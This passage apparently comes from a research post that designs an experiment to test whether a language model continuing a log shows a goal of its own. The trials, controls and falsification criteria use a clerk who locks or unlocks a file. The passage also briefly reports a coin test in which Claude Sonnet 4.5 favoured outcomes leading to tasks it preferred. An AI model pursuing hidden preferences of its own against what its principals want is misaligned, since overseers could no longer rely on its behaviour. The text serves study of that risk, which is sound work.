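This gives 16 combinations. With 100 differently worded logs for each, there are 1,600 trials, and a rate of 50% has a standard error of 1.25 percentage points. Because everything is balanced, each explanation predicts that the first choice will depart from 50% on a different measure:

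| Explanation | Chooses "velk" | Does what the clerk wants | Gets repetitive text | Locks the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractors only | Far from 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent-like characters | 50% | Well above 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Seeks easy predictions | 50% | 50% | Well above 50% | 50% |
| Own goal of protecting the records | 50% | 50% | 50% | Well above 50% |

After a failure, a mere attractor should repeat the old command, while the other three should take the longer route to the result they favour.

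The controls matter as much as the main trials. In 400 further logs, no character has a preference and the clerk tosses a coin to choose the command, so a predictor without a goal should give each command a probability of about 50%. In a coin test by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the side that led to a task it preferred, which suggests that some post-trained models would depart from 50%. Another set of logs replaces the file with a lamp, to check whether the model generally favours one kind of result. The tester also randomises the order of the earlier entries, measures the model's log loss on both kinds of text, and presents half the logs as ordinary work and half as an exercise. The sampler uses a temperature of 1 and discards no tokens.

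These results would count against each explanation:

- Attractors only: the model changes commands when their effects change, and takes the longer route after a failure.
- Agent-like characters: the model keeps locking the file when the clerk wants it unlocked, or favours locking in the coin trials.
- Easy predictions: the model gets the repetitive text only about half the time, although its log loss on that text is much lower.
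- Own goals: the model locks the file about half the time in both the main trials and the coin trials. This rules out only a goal about the records, so the tester would have to repeat the experiment with other outcomes.

A mixed result is quite likely, in which the model portrays the clerk but also favours one outcome. For example, it might lock the file in 95% of trials when the clerk wants it locked and in 35% when he doesn't. If both kinds of trial were equally common, it would do what he wants 80% of the time and lock the file 65% of the time.

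Because the task is only to continue a log, the tester can run it on a base model and each of its later checkpoints, such as those of Olmo 3. If the base model showed no bias towards locking but a later checkpoint did, the bias would have come from post-training. The experiment still couldn't show whether the bias belonged to the network or to the Assistant, influencing the text even when the model writes as the clerk.
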